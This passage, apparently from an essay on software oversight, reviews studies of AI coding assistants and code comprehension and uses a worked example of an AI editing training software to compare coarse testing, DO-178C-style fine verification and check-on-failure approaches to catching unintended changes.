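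Passing tests can also be a poor guide to whether someone can predict the effects of a change. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application were 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

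Some of those questions asked what would happen if someone removed a piece of code, which is close to what a person needs to know to change a system safely. One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got no points on these questions. Students who improved most on the tests tended to do worse on the questions, although the pattern wasn't statistically significant after Qiao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. All the students worked without Copilot first, so they should have known the application better by the time they used Copilot.

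Other studies are similarly limited. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) observed ten developers. One with a medium grasp of the code completed the task, and so did another who understood it better and drew a fuller diagram of its structure. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) measured understanding by how well people found deliberately inserted errors. Participants remembered more of the code they had written than of the code AI had generated, but the researchers acknowledge that their test may have measured memory rather than understanding.

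Together, the studies show that people can complete small, well-specified changes without understanding much of the code. They don't show whether those changes were safe, since the tests covered the requested features but not rare harms elsewhere.

### When an AI changes the implementation

Suppose the even rule holds because the training software repairs faults in scraped code. The engineer has learned that only the total affects the score. An AI then removes the repair step to save time, so the uneven rule holds instead. The two rules give the same score for any mix without scraped code and different scores for every other mix. This case is a problem for each of the three common views on how much the engineer needed to know.

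#### Coarse knowledge with strong tests

Some people think it is enough to know what a system should do and to test whether it does. The student who passed nine tests described using "my knowledge of the larger picture" while AI handled the smaller tasks. A student in Balepur's study asked what the point of learning it all was when AI could build it. Parnas's information hiding is a more careful version of this view, since it lets people ignore the inside of a module only if they can learn everything they need from its interface.

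The engineer can use tests to detect when the rule no longer holds. Suppose there is one test for each total, and the engineer reruns all five after every change. Any mix with a total of 3 or 4 contains scraped code, so at least two scores will change.

The tests could miss a smaller change. If the AI's edit affects only the mix with two units of scraped code and no reviewed code, the tests detect it only if the engineer used that mix for a total of 2. Three mixes give that total, so an engineer choosing at random has a one-in-three chance of picking it. If the edit makes the model leak passwords after one unit of scraped code instead of two, no test of the score will reveal it. Strong tests can replace detailed knowledge of the code, but someone still has to know which effects and realisations to test.

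#### Fine knowledge of critical parts

Aviation takes a stricter approach. DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. At higher levels, developers must show in finer detail that their tests have exercised the code.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a fatal crash | Each condition in a decision, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
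| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing under the standard |

Each of the top three levels also includes the requirements of the levels below it. Suppose the order software has a rule that blocks any unapproved order that contains two units of scraped code. The table shows three tests of the rule.

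| Scraped code | Approved? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | No | Block |
| 0 units | No | Allow |
| 2 units | Yes | Allow |

Level C requires only that every line of code runs, and a test with two unapproved units runs the line that blocks the order. Level B also requires both outcomes, so it adds the test with no scraped code. Level A adds the test with approval, to show that approval alone can change the result. If an AI accidentally deletes the approval condition, the software still passes the first two tests but fails the third. Level A testing therefore resembles an intervention, because it changes one condition while keeping the others fixed.

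At Level A, developers must also check any machine code they can't trace back to the source, rather than assume that the compiler adds nothing harmful. The standard requires more detailed evidence as the consequences of failure grow, but no single person has to know all of it. For the most critical software, people who didn't write it must do more of the checks.

This approach depends on knowing which parts are critical. Someone who thought the repair step was for tidying files might have given it a low level, and the AI could then remove it with little scrutiny. Detailed knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who had memorised all nine scores would be as wrong about the new software as one who knew only the five totals. DO-178C therefore requires developers to work out which parts a change affects and verify them again.

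Thoroughly testing the training software doesn't show what a trained model has learned. A training run on two units of reviewed code could exercise nearly every line of that software without showing how scraped code would affect the model.

#### Coarse knowledge until a check fails

Programmers often start with a rough idea of a program and read more closely when they need to. Researchers have long distinguished this from tracing a whole program before changing it, and the same engineer may do either, depending on the task. Qiao and colleagues cite observations of professional developers who repeatedly moved between levels of abstraction as they worked. In their own study, students who understood the application better returned to look at code after writing it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others.

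In the example, the engineer might order two units, receive one of each kind and expect a score of 60. The model scores 45 instead. The engineer can then keep the total at two, vary the mix, and discover that scraped code now lowers the score. This takes far less effort than studying every mix in advance.

But if the first orders happen to contain only reviewed code, the score stays at 60 and the engineer has no reason to look further. The leak is a more serious problem, because checking the score would not reveal it. The first sign may be a stranger using a stolen password, and by then a finer description would come too late to prevent the harm.

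Changing a system with only a coarse understanding of it is safer when failures are visible and reversible. An engineer can sometimes make them so by trying a change on a small model before training a large one, but a learning rate that works on a small model can ruin a larger one.
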